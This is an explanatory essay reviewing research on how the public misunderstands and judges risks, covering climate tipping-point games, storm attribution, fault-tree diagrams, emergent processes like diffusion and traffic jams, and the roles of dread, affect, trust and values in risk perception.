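Surveys give different impressions of how well the public understands climate tipping points. In 2021 Ipsos MORI polled people in the G20 countries for the Global Commons Alliance, a coalition of environmental organisations, and 73 percent agreed that human action had brought the Earth close to tipping points. But agreeing takes no knowledge of the mechanism, and people worried about the climate tend to agree with any alarming statement about it. In *Missing the (tipping) point* (2024), Christina Nadeau, Manjana Milkoreit and colleagues studied knowledge more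 directly in Norway and found that few people knew much about the idea. Reading about tipping points raised concern only a little more than reading about climate change in general did.

The word "abrupt" may cause some of the confusion, as it did in the interviews about the IPCC's vocabulary. An ice sheet can pass a point after which its collapse is unavoidable and still take many lifetimes to melt. People who expect a tipping point to be a sudden disaster would see nothing happen and might conclude that the scientists were wrong.

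### Games with a dangerous threshold

People who know about a threshold may still fail to avoid it. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with a game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could pay into a common pool, and if the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. Before paying, they could propose a group target and pledge contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

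When players knew the threshold was 150 units, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about how much they would lose by missing it made little difference. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, contributions fell sharply and groups almost always suffered the loss.

A simplified game with invented numbers shows why. Ten players have 40 euros each, and each loses 30 euros unless the group pays in a total of 100. If the other nine each pay 10, the last player would save at most 10 euros by holding back but lose 30, so she pays. Nobody has a reason to cheat once the group has settled on equal shares, so the players mainly have to agree on a plan and believe that the others will follow it.

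If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 euros, each extra euro within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. On average, this saves the player who pays the euro 30 cents and the group as a whole 3 euros. A selfish player therefore keeps her money, whatever the others do, and ten selfish players each lose 30 euros when they could have prevented the loss by contributing 15 euros each.

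When the threshold is uncertain, a single owner of all ten accounts would pay 150 euros to be safe, more than the 100 that a known threshold requires. Ten separate players, who would each have paid 10 to meet a known threshold, now pay nothing. Lewandowsky and colleagues' argument that uncertainty can be a reason to do more applies to the single owner, but not to a player who gets back only a tenth of the benefit.

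So reducing the uncertainty should help only if the range becomes narrow enough. In the invented game, a range narrower than 30 euros makes each extra euro worth more than a euro to the player who pays it. For example, with a range from 90 to 110 euros, each extra euro lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points and is worth 1.50 euros to that player. Barrett and Dannenberg looked for such a dividing line in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) by running the game with ranges of different widths. As the theory predicted, groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

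This result is the best reason to think that the players weren't confused. People who failed to grasp thresholds, or who used uncertainty as an excuse for wishful thinking, would have no reason to change their behaviour near the point where the incentives change. Players did not follow the theory exactly, since many paid something when a purely self-interested player would have paid nothing, but this made disaster less likely. By the standards that psychologists apply to individual judgement, holding back was therefore mostly a sensible response to the incentives, even though every member of the group ended up worse off.

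An experiment could resolve the remaining doubt by giving one person all ten accounts. If she also paid too little when the threshold was uncertain, misunderstanding would be part of the problem, and explaining the odds better might help. If she paid the full 150, players would need binding agreements or penalties for holding back far more than lessons in probability.

The laboratory problem was also easier than the real one in one respect, because every player knew that a threshold existed and what crossing it would cost. Voters often know neither, and governments that know both still face the same incentives as the players. Barrett and Dannenberg think those incentives explain why countries agree on a common goal for avoiding dangerous climate change and then act as if the danger did not exist.

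## Outcomes with many interacting causes

Anglers will want to know what killed the fish in the lake. Fertiliser fed the algae, the mud released more phosphorus, and a hot, still week may have used up the last of the oxygen, but perhaps none of these would have killed the fish alone. People who look for a single cause may attribute to it an outcome that several causes produced together, such as a flood in a warming climate. They may also look for a leader or a plan behind a pattern that nobody directed, such as a traffic jam.

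### Did climate change cause this storm?

Hurricanes hit Texas long before anyone burned much oil, and a storm like Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, could have formed in a cooler world. Warming and natural variability act together, so scientists ask how much more likely or more severe warming made an event. One method is to simulate the climate with and without human influence and count how often the event occurs in each. If its yearly chance is p₀ without warming and p₁ with it, the share of such events that warming adds is

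(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Dryden Steratore (2019), in *Public Understanding of Climate Science, Extreme Weather and Climate Attribution*, cites a study in which climate change could raise the yearly chance of rainfall like Harvey's from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100. In that changed climate, 19 of every 20 such storms (95 percent) would be extra ones, but nobody could identify the one that would have happened anyway. Another study suggests that climate change may have increased Harvey's rainfall by 40 percent, which would mean that warming supplied about 29 percent of the rain that fell. The 95 percent and 29 percent figures are compatible, though readers could easily take them for rival answers, because the first concerns how often such storms happen and the second how much rain a single storm brings. A moderate increase in rain can make an extreme total much more likely.

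Dryden Steratore interviewed 28 people in Pennsylvania, most of them young, educated and liberal. All 28 expected extra carbon dioxide to cause warmer temperatures and more extreme weather, but none could fully explain how emissions lead to warming and then to storms. Thirteen thought that carbon dioxide makes holes in the ozone layer, a problem with different causes. When asked what evidence would show that climate change makes hurricanes more likely, one person answered that the hurricanes were happening. A few others suggested comparing present weather with historical records, which is much closer to what scientists do.

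She then showed them a spinner board, a wheel with a pointer and a narrow red slice. If the pointer lands on red, the storm comes that year. A storm with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 gets a slice 3.6 degrees wide, and two spins in a row can both land on it, just as a "100-year flood" can happen two years running. All 28 people said that the slice should widen if climate change made the storm more likely, and they could accurately explain the board as if to a friend. This is encouraging, but the test was easy, because the question already stated that the storm became more likely and they knew that red meant a storm. Nobody compared the boards with a plain sentence, or checked whether people who had seen them would stop asking for a yes or no about a particular storm.

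Dryden Steratore's larger study used a non-representative sample of 250 Americans, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person sorted 21 kinds of event into those that could be evidence of man-made climate change and those that could not. The table shows some of the results.

| Event | Share who said it could be evidence |
|---|---|
| Holes in the ozone layer | 81% |
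| Heat waves | 75% |
| Wildfires | 75% |
| Floods | 68% |
| Hurricanes | 64% |
| Heavy rainfall | 57% |
| Tornadoes | 53% |
| Earthquakes | 32% |
| Volcanic eruptions | 20% |

Dryden Steratore included the ozone hole as a false example of an effect of climate change, but more people chose it than any real effect. Nearly a third chose earthquakes. At least some people seem to treat climate change as a general cause of environmental harm, and so connect it with harms that have other causes.

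The same people then read 45 invented headlines forecasting how many hurricanes of a given strength would hit the United States over the next decade. Half judged whether each number was normal, and the others judged whether it was evidence of global warming. Those who doubted climate change called the numbers abnormal about as readily as believers did, but the forecasts had to be higher before they called them evidence of warming.

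Dryden Steratore describes this as a perceptual bias, though the doubters may have been reasoning correctly. Suppose a headline is twice as likely to be true if the world is warming. By Bayes' rule, someone who was 90 percent sure of warming should become about 95 percent sure, and someone who was 10 percent sure should become about 18 percent sure. The evidence is equally strong for both, but the doubter can reasonably say she is still unconvinced. She would be wrong only if she said the headline was no evidence at all, and the question didn't distinguish between these two responses.

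The study also can't show who was right about the hurricanes. Dryden Steratore counted any number of hurricanes above the historical average as evidence of warming because her interviewees did. She says Atlantic hurricanes have been getting stronger but not significantly more frequent. A high score therefore measures agreement with the lay theory.

### Causes left off the diagram

People judging the risks of a machine often depend on somebody else's list of what could go wrong. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) reported that people shown a diagram of car faults with some branches removed underestimated how many failures the missing branches would account for. The table gives the average percentage of failures that each group of students attributed to each branch.

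| Branch | Full diagram (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | – |
| Starting system | 20 | – | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | – |
| Ignition system | 14 | – | 34 |
| Engine | 8 | 12 | – |
| Mischief | 5 | – | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| Correct figure for "all other" | 8 | 47 | 61 |

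The last row adds the missing branches to "all other problems", using the estimates of people who saw the full diagram. Students moved only 16 percent of the missing share to that category in one version and 28 percent in the other. They gave the rest to the branches they could still see, so the estimated share of failures caused by the battery rose from about a quarter to more than two-fifths. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail, which suggests that leaving causes off a list can make a machine seem safer.

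The professional mechanics did better, though not well, recovering about 41 percent of the missing share. Slovic and colleagues described them as almost as insensitive as laypeople, which seems too harsh because they recovered roughly twice as much. Only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full diagram and 16 with the shortened one, so the exact figure is uncertain. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still failed to adjust completely.

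A reader who trusts the person who drew the diagram might reasonably assume that it includes the main causes, in which case a low estimate for "all other problems" would reflect trust rather than poor reasoning. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by varying the credibility of the cover story. They also tested whether people fail to think of unlisted causes and whether they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. A corroded cable, for instance, could count as a battery problem or a starting problem. Russo and Kolzow concluded that the failure to think of unlisted causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about the categories could add to it.

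Even a complete list of causes can mislead if they affect one another. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems that were meant to be independent, but their electrical cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Several early flights of the DC-10 airliner failed because its designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Slovic and colleagues, who collected these cases, add one that involves people's behaviour. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also make the flood plain feel safe, so more people build there. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is larger than before the dams were built, an effect that an engineer studying only the dam would miss.

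### Patterns without a leader

Unlike the fire at Browns Ferry, an emergent process such as dye spreading through water has no starting point to find.

If a tank starts with 1,000 dye molecules in its left half and none in its right, and each molecule has a 10 percent chance of crossing the middle in any minute, about 100 cross to the right in the first minute. In the second, about 90 cross to the right and 10 come back, so the right half gains about 80. Eventually each half holds about 500, and about 50 cross in each direction every minute. The colour has then stopped changing, although the molecules are moving as much as before. The dye appeared to flow to the right only because more molecules started on the left.

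Chi contrasts this with the circulation of the blood, point by point. The table restates her ten features.

| Feature | Blood circulating | Dye spreading |
|---|---|---|
| What the parts do | Different jobs: valves open and close, chambers contract | All molecules move about and collide |
| Which parts interact | Only particular ones | Any molecule can hit any other |
| Timing | The heart's upper chambers contract before the lower ones | Collisions happen everywhere at once |
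| Dependence | Each step needs the one before | A collision here doesn't depend on one elsewhere |
| When the flow stops | The parts have stopped too | The molecules keep colliding |
| What produces the pattern | Particular groups of parts produce particular aspects of it | All the molecules together |
| Effect of a single part | A hole in the heart's dividing wall makes circulation less efficient | Removing some molecules still leaves a flow |
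| Direction | The valves open the way the blood flows | A molecule can move against the flow |
| Importance | A failing chamber matters more than a leaking valve | No collision matters more than another |
| Purpose | The parts serve the delivery of oxygen | No molecule moves in order to spread the dye |

According to Chi, students misunderstand diffusion because they give it features from the middle column. One 13- or 14-year-old, explaining how gases cross the walls of the lungs, said that oxygen comes in and then carbon dioxide goes out, because the carbon dioxide "wants to get out into a lower concentration". The student put the two movements in sequence, treated each gas as a group with its own job, and gave the carbon dioxide a goal.

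People who apply several features of direct processes at once end up imagining a leader. Chi's example is a flock of birds flying in a V, which people think the front bird is guiding, although each bird is only responding to others. The education researcher Mitchel Resnick called this tendency the "centralized mindset". He and Uri Wilensky studied it with StarLogo, a program in which students set simple rules for many simulated animals or cars and watch how the whole group behaves. Grotzer, Solis and Derbiszewska (2014) recount in *Leveraging Fourth and Sixth Graders' Experiences to Reveal Understanding* that the results often surprised the middle and high school students who took part, because the students had expected something to be in control.

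A second difficulty is that a group can do the opposite of what its members do, as a traffic jam shows. Suppose that every two seconds one car drives away from the front of a jam and another stops at the back, and that each car takes up 8 metres of road. The jam stays the same length but moves backwards at 4 metres a second, or about 14 kilometres an hour, while every car in it moves only forwards. A driver at the back may blame an accident or a bad driver ahead, even though there may be neither.

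Looking for someone in charge is often sensible, however, because families, schools, sports teams and companies do have people in charge. If solvent is leaking into the reservoir, the town is right to look for the factory. The same habit misleads people about the algae in the lake. If 200 farms each supply half a percent of the fertiliser, closing one would make no noticeable difference, and no farmer intended to harm the lake. Someone who insists on finding a culprit will either blame one farmer unfairly or decide that nobody is responsible.

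### Whether people lack the idea

Chi argues that people find emergent processes such as diffusion hard to understand because they lack the category of emergent process, or at least don't know it well enough to use it. If she is right, students who are taught more facts about diffusion will only fit them into the wrong category, so they would first have to learn what an emergent process is.

Her main evidence is that students learn about blood circulation more successfully than about diffusion. In one study, 24 students aged about 13 read 101 sentences on circulation. Before reading, half thought that blood travels in a single loop between the heart and the body. Afterwards only one did, and 71 percent understood that there is a second loop through the lungs. In two studies of diffusion, about 3 of 100 students in one and 1 of 252 in the other showed a sound understanding.

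The gap is very large, but the two studies are only loosely comparable. The circulation study took place in a laboratory, where some students had to explain each sentence to themselves. The diffusion study took place in classrooms with 100 students and used an earlier edition of the textbook. The researchers also measured understanding differently. Chi points out that textbooks explain diffusion badly, for example by saying that molecules move from high to low concentration, as if none went the other way. She acknowledged in 2005 that she had not yet tested the theory systematically. An earlier version of it held that students mistake processes for substances, as when they think of heat as something a metal bar contains, but this could not explain why they misunderstand diffusion, which they already know is a process.

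The two columns of the table may also be less separate than the theory requires. Chi says a traffic jam has all the features of an emergent process, but its interactions are limited and happen in order, as they do in the heart, because a driver reacts mainly to the car directly ahead and braking passes from one car to the next. If real processes mix features from both columns, students may need to learn which ones apply in each case rather than acquire a new category.

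Sharona Levy and Wilensky reported in 2008 that children can reason about complex systems by inventing groups of intermediate size. They interviewed ten sixth graders, aged about 11 or 12, about familiar situations. According to a summary by Grotzer and colleagues, the children explained how a class scatters across a gym by describing rows or small clusters, and how a rumour spreads by imagining each child telling a group of three or four. When discussing a disease among deer, they talked about families of deer. They could work out what happened in a small group and use it to think about the whole population. Levy and Wilensky concluded that children can build on what they already know, which suggests that children do not lack a category for such systems.

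Chi could reply that these tasks may not involve emergence as she defines it. In gym class the teacher tells the children to spread out, so everyone intends the final pattern. A rumour passes along a chain, and Chi and her collaborators later classed chains and simple sums as direct processes. They reserved "emergent" for cases in which interactions affect other interactions. Grotzer and colleagues illustrate the difference with noise. If everyone in a room shouts, the noise adds up. If people talk in pairs, they interact. If each pair then raises its voice to be heard over the others, the interactions affect one another, and the room gets louder and louder though nobody wants it to.

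Grotzer and colleagues interviewed eight children from the fourth and sixth grades, before and after lessons on such processes. The children reasoned about shared causes better than the researchers had expected, and some combined central and shared control in one explanation. So they could follow much of what Resnick's students had found surprising. They had the most trouble when interactions affected one another, which are the cases Chi considers truly emergent.

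Joshua Danish and colleagues studied even younger children, first and second graders, who used a simulation of a beehive to compare bees that collect nectar alone with bees that dance to tell one another where it is. The children became better at describing what the hive does as a whole. Grotzer and colleagues doubt how much this proves, because a child could have seen that dancing brought in nectar faster without working out how the bees' separate actions produced that result.

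People may lack a mental category for systems in which many parts keep adjusting to one another, or they may find such systems harder to understand as the number of interactions they have to follow grows. The evidence fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The two explanations call for different lessons, but either problem would lead people to misjudge these systems.

Nearly all of this research on emergence tested students learning science, and some studies had only eight or ten of them. Their mistakes may come partly from poor textbooks or from not having studied the subject yet. Adults have spent years in queues, markets and traffic, and may understand these better than a child understands molecules. Chi suggests that the preference for direct causes may be innate, in which case adults would share it, but school tests of diffusion can't establish that. The students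 also didn't judge how dangerous anything was, so their answers don't show whether someone who looks for a leader in a flock of birds would misjudge the risk of a power grid, a financial market or a group of interacting AI agents.

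## From misunderstanding to judgements of risk

Suppose a resident hears that the factory has cut its leak and concludes that the reservoir is getting cleaner, although more solvent still enters than drains away. She expects less harm, worries less and votes against paying for a filter, so her mistake seems to have affected what the town does. But filters are expensive, so she might have voted the same way even after a lesson on stocks and flows.

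Other errors could work similarly. Someone who projects exponential growth as a straight line expects harm to arrive later than it will, and someone who blames a single culprit may think a hazard is easier to control than it is. Such errors affect policy only if they change what people believe about the harm, that belief changes how much they worry, and the worry changes what they want done. Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly for climate change, and found weaker links than the size of the errors would suggest.

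### Accumulation and climate policy

Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggested that people who misunderstand accumulation may see little harm in delaying emission cuts. For about ten years, hardly anyone checked whether people who fail the climate stabilisation task are also the ones who want to delay cuts.

Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, gave 141 staff and students at the University of Western Australia a multiple-choice version of the task, and 44 percent chose the right graph on their first attempt. Participants also said whether the world should wait until the problem was certain, take cheap measures gradually or act now. Success on the task did not significantly predict their choice at the end of the session, though the result was close to the usual cut-off (p = 0.066). The test was also weak because nobody in the sample had wanted to wait, even at the start,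 so it left out the people Sterman was writing about.

The share of participants who wanted to act now rose from 69 to 81 percent during the session. By then they had read about the carbon cycle and thought about the problem, and most had discussed it with others. The study had no comparison group that skipped the task, so it is unclear what changed their minds.

Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019) met a similar difficulty in *Knowing how and knowing when*, which tested 214 people taking a free online course on sustainability. Only 21 percent, about 45 people, solved the task. Of the 167 who also answered a question about policy, 93 percent wanted strong action immediately. At least 110 people must therefore have supported strong action without solving the task, so people can want emissions cut without understanding accumulation. But the sample had too few opponents to show whether misunderstanding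 leads some people to oppose action. *Knowing More than You Think*, a master's thesis by Ferring and Reckermann (2019) on 131 Swedish engineering students, found no clear correlation between failing such tasks and opinions on cutting emissions.

The task may also be a poor measure of what people know. In one of Sterner's groups, 17 percent chose the right emissions graph, but 70 percent gave the right answer when asked directly how a bath's inflow and outflow must compare for the water level to stabilise. Some wrong answers should also lead people to want deeper cuts than the right answer would, rather than make delay look safe. For example, some people reasoned that emissions had exceeded removal for a century and would now have to fall below it before the concentration could stop rising.

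Another approach is to teach people and see whether those who learn most also change their minds most. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) studied 2,042 participants in eight countries who played World Climate, a game in which players negotiate as United Nations delegates and a computer model shows how their pledges would affect the climate. Among those who answered a question on accumulation both before and after playing, the share who got it right rose from 33 to 50 percent. But those who improved on this question did not show larger gains in their sense of urgency or intention to act.

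Intention rose most among people whose sense of urgency rose most, and urgency rose with knowledge of what climate change does, such as raising sea levels. So some kinds of knowledge may matter indirectly, but the effect looks small. Multiplying the coefficients for the two links, 0.28 and 0.34, suggests that a gain of one standard deviation in knowledge of impacts goes with about a tenth of a standard deviation more intention. Even this estimate assumes that knowledge causes urgency, and the researchers found an almost equally strong association in the other direction. They also measured understanding of accumulation with a single question, which would hide a weak link.

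Explaining how greenhouse gases trap heat has had a clearer effect, though on belief and not on policy. Aron (2022), in *Science Communication*, describes experiments in which people read a 400-word explanation. When the researchers tested them again after a delay, their knowledge had risen by 28 percent on average and their acceptance that the planet is warming by 9 percent. In an earlier survey of visitors to San Diego's parks, 80 percent accepted that the planet was warming but only 3 percent could name the greenhouse effect, so most of those who accepted it must have had other reasons, such as trust in scientists.

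Lammers and colleagues' coronavirus experiment is still the best evidence for the whole path from misunderstanding to judgement of risk. People who worked through the doublings step by step became slightly more willing to accept a lockdown. An epidemic that doubles every three days may be an unusually favourable case for finding this effect, because the mistake concerns the next two weeks and few people had a settled opinion on lockdowns in March 2020.

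### Dread and unfamiliarity

If misunderstanding explains little, something else must explain why people fear some technologies much more than others. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked laypeople and professional risk assessors to judge how risky thirty activities and technologies were. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the professionals ranked it twentieth. Overestimated deaths can't account for the laypeople's ranking, since even strong opponents of nuclear power thought it killed very few people a year.

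The psychologists then had people rate the same thirty items on nine characteristics, including whether people choose to run the risk, whether they can control it, how new it is and whether it can kill many people at once. Laypeople and experts gave similar ratings on average. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so psychologists usually reduce them to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards score high on dread if they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and high on unfamiliarity if they seem new, invisible or slow to show their effects.

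Medical X-rays and nuclear power both expose people to radiation, but the public judges them very differently. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, reports that the public consistently rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and X-rays and radon as much lower ones. Most radiation experts see less danger than the public does in nuclear power and waste, and more in X-rays and radon. General ignorance of radiation would not produce this pattern, because it should distort judgements of all four in much the same direction.

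The correlation between average ratings of dread and risk across thirty technologies doesn't show that dread makes a technology seem risky, since people may also come to dread whatever they already think is dangerous. The potential for catastrophe also explained only part of the risk ratings, because most of the thirty technologies could hardly cause a catastrophe.

Ratings of dread may also hide the errors in reasoning that dread is supposed to replace as an explanation of how people judge risk. Suppose two people agree that a reactor accident would kill 10,000 people. One assumes that the safety systems fail independently, puts the yearly chance of an accident at one in a million, and so expects 0.01 deaths a year. The other remembers that a single fire can disable several systems, puts the chance at one in 10,000, and so expects one death a year. Both might rate nuclear power as catastrophic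 and dreadful, and their ratings would not show that one thinks an accident is 100 times as likely as the other does.

### Judging by feeling

Activities that are dangerous and useless tend to die out, so among those that survive, the riskier ones should generally offer larger benefits. But the riskier people think something is, the less useful they think it is. To explain this, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that people consult their feelings about a technology, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. If people like the technology, they judge its risk to be low and its benefit high, and if they dislike it, the reverse.

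In their first experiment, some people rated risks and benefits under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis. The negative relationship between the two ratings was stronger for this group, as one would expect if it came from a quick feeling. In the second, people read information chosen to make them like a technology, such as nuclear power, more or less. Information about only the risk or only the benefit changed judgements of both. People who read that the benefits were large, for example, also judged the risk to be lower.

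Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment in two larger studies. They found the same strong negative relationship for three technologies, except that learning that a technology had few benefits didn't make people think it riskier.

People might also link high benefit to low risk by inference rather than feeling. A reader who learns that a reactor produces cheap, reliable power might sensibly infer that competent people run it and that accidents are therefore less likely. The time-pressure result is harder to explain this way, but hurried people might make their second answer fit their first. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* points out that studies had asked people to judge risk and benefit together, and that nobody had checked whether the relationship holds when people judge them separately, which the paper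 set out to do.

If the affect heuristic works as Finucane and colleagues describe, the path described at the start of this section can also run in the opposite direction. A person may overestimate a technology's chance of failure because she dislikes it. Correcting her estimate would then do little to change her opinion.

### Trust in the people in charge

Most people can't inspect a reactor or test their own water, so they have to decide whether to believe those who can. Slovic lists trust in a technology's managers as part of what affects whether people accept its risks.

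Trust can separate two people who reason equally well. Suppose two residents both think there is a 10 percent chance that the reservoir is polluted, and the factory's manager announces that the water is safe. The first believes that he would always admit to pollution, so for her the chance falls to zero. The second thinks that he would say the same in nine out of ten cases of pollution. By Bayes' rule, her estimate becomes

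(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

She has learned almost nothing from the announcement. Her doubts are about the manager, but an engineer who sees only that she is still worried might conclude that she hasn't understood the test results and explain them again.

But trust also involves a belief about facts. Whether the manager would hide pollution is a factual question, and his record is evidence about the answer, so someone can be wrong about him as well as about the solvent. It is also hard to tell from surveys whether distrust makes people fear a technology or fear of a technology makes them distrust whoever runs it.

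### Values and numeracy

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) compares misunderstanding and values as explanations of how people judge climate risk. If people worry too little about the climate because they can't follow the science, those who are better at science and numbers should worry more. According to the rival theory, cultural cognition, people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups.

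In a January 2010 survey, a nationally representative sample of 1,540 Americans rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and answered 8 questions on basic science and 14 on working with numbers. One of the number questions described lily pads that double in area every day and cover a lake on day 48. Only 27 percent of participants knew that the lily pads cover half the lake on day 47. Only 3 percent solved a problem about breast cancer screening, although it gave the chances as counts.

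Two more sets of questions measured values. Kahan and colleagues called people "hierarchical individualists" if they leaned towards social hierarchy and wanted the government to leave individuals alone, and "egalitarian communitarians" if they leaned the opposite way on both. Hierarchical individualists are usually more sceptical of environmental risks, which seem to justify restricting business, while egalitarian communitarians are more suspicious of industry.

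People who scored higher on numeracy and science literacy worried slightly less about climate change. The correlation was −0.09 for numeracy and −0.05 for science literacy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Values mattered far more, with egalitarian communitarians rating the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. These scores alone accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in people's risk ratings, and adding values raised this to 30 percent.

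The gap between the two groups was also wider among people with higher scores. The table shows ratings calculated from the published regression for people one standard deviation below and above average in combined science literacy and numeracy, and one standard deviation from average on both value scales.

| Risk | Outlook | Low skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Egalitarian communitarian | 8.2 | 8.4 |
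| Climate change | Hierarchical individualist | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Nuclear power | Egalitarian communitarian | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Nuclear power | Hierarchical individualist | 6.2 | 4.0 |

On climate change, most of the gap exists among people with low scores, and greater skill widens it by only about a point. Allowing for this widening improved the regression's fit by less than one percentage point, and the improvement was barely statistically significant. The paper's title makes the effect sound larger than it is. But the gap doesn't shrink as skill rises, which it would if the sceptics merely lacked skill.

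The results for nuclear power give more support to the idea that understanding matters. Skill accounted for 9 percent of the variation, and people with better scores thought nuclear power less dangerous, as experts do, whatever their values. The difference was about twice as large among hierarchical individualists as in the other group. The climate results therefore do not show that knowledge never changes how people judge a technology.

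The survey also had no questions about stocks, flows or delays. It measured general ability, so it can't show what would happen if someone corrected a particular mistake about the climate.

### Why skill might widen the gap

Kahan and colleagues suggest that people use their reasoning skill to protect their standing with others. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about the climate may lose friends at work, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls global warming a hoax. Neither can noticeably change the climate by being right. Each therefore benefits from sharing their friends' beliefs, and better reasoners are better at finding arguments for those beliefs. The result is bad for everyone, much as in the threshold games, where each player sensibly kept her money and the group met with disaster.

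But a survey taken at one time can't reveal people's motives. In Scientific American, Fischhoff offers simpler explanations for why knowledgeable people disagree more. These people may be more likely to know their party's position, more confident in arguing for it, or quicker to notice that a survey question gives them a chance to express it.

Kahan, Peters and two other researchers tested the idea of biased reasoning in an experiment on what they called motivated numeracy. People read a small table of invented results, for example on whether gun control reduces crime. Such tables are easy to misread because the groups differ in size. If crime fell in 200 of 300 cities with gun control and in 90 of 100 cities without it, more cities improved with gun control, but a smaller share of them did (67 percent against 90). Numerate people were better at comparing shares instead of counts, but mainly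 when the right answer suited their politics.

Later tests have mostly gone against this result:

- Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people's politics affected how they read the data, but not that the effect was stronger among the numerate. A guest article on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), disputed whether their study was a fair replication.
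- Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration. They reported reproducing the effect, but numerate people were no more polarised than others.
- *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) gives its result for a large American sample in its title.

The philosophical article *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several more failed replications, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), and describes the science as unsettled.

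These failures weaken Kahan's explanation more than the survey finding, which other researchers have reproduced for climate change. *Understanding factual belief polarization* reports that educated and politically interested citizens disagreed more about the facts of global warming, but found no such pattern for immigration. These citizens also gave more accurate answers on both subjects, so people can become better informed and more divided at the same time. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* objects that Kahan's explanation rests on a few issues, and that better reasoners rarely hold more anti-scientific views.

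During the Covid-19 pandemic, American Democrats and Republicans with better reasoning skills differed more in some of their beliefs about the disease than those with weaker skills. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* found that most of this pattern disappeared after accounting for which media people trusted, though it remained for perceived risk. Skilled reasoners who rely on different sources can reach different conclusions even if they have no wish to please their friends. *Numeracy and COVID-19* found no link between numeracy and people's attitudes and behaviour.

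### Whose concept of risk should count

Even a perfectly informed public might rank risks differently from the experts. Suppose three hazards each cause an average of ten deaths a year. One kills mountaineers, who chose to climb. Another kills people who live beside a factory, never agreed to the danger and get nothing from its profits. The third has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people in one town. The three are equally bad if only expected deaths count, but people who also care about consent, fairness or the survival of whole communities will judge them differently without having made a mistake in arithmetic.

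Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded from their own results that laypeople's ideas about risk are consistent, reasonable and broader than those of most technical experts. A National Academies guide to risk controversies calls the contrast between "actual" and "perceived" risk misconceived, and describes experts and laypeople as working on different problems. Counting deaths also involves a choice of values, because it treats ten deaths at age 80 as equal to ten at age 8, although the children lose several times as many years of life.

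Some disputes that seem to be about a technology's risks are actually about its other consequences. In Scientific American, Fischhoff describes people who favour capturing carbon dioxide but oppose doing it at coal-fired power stations, because cleaner coal might make blowing the tops off mountains to mine coal more acceptable. Better figures on the safety of carbon storage would not resolve their objection.

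Sunstein accepts that people can reasonably care about more than the number of deaths, but he doubts that this explains most public fears. People may demand protection from a vivid danger because it comes easily to mind, and neglect a duller one that kills far more people. According to Kahan and colleagues, he thinks Americans overestimate the risk of terrorism and underestimate that of climate change for this reason. He has also treated cultural cognition as another mental shortcut that people use when they can't assess the evidence. Kahan's survey counts against that claim, since skilled people relied on their values at least as much as others did. But it doesn't answer Sunstein's main worry, because fears that fit people's values can still lead to money being spent on the wrong risks.

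Suppose the town can afford either to remove the last traces of solvent from the reservoir, which would prevent one death, or to seal houses against radon, which would prevent 20. A resident who knows these figures and still prefers the first must think that one death from solvent matters more than 20 from radon. She may have a reason, for example that a company put the solvent there without asking anyone. But a resident who has never heard of radon, or who believes that the solvent will kill hundreds, is choosing against her own wishes, and respecting her values would mean correcting what she believes about the risks.

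### Telling a mistake from a difference in values

The most direct way to test whether a suspected misunderstanding affects someone's judgement is to correct it and see whether the judgement changes. For climate policy, researchers could recruit both people who want to wait and people who want to act, teach a random half of them how accumulation works, and ask everyone about policy some weeks later. They would also have to check that the lesson worked. If people learned the principle and their views changed, misunderstanding was part of the reason for their earlier views. If they learned it and still wanted to wait, their reasons probably lay elsewhere. If they learned nothing, the experiment would leave the question open. None of the climate studies described here combined all these features.

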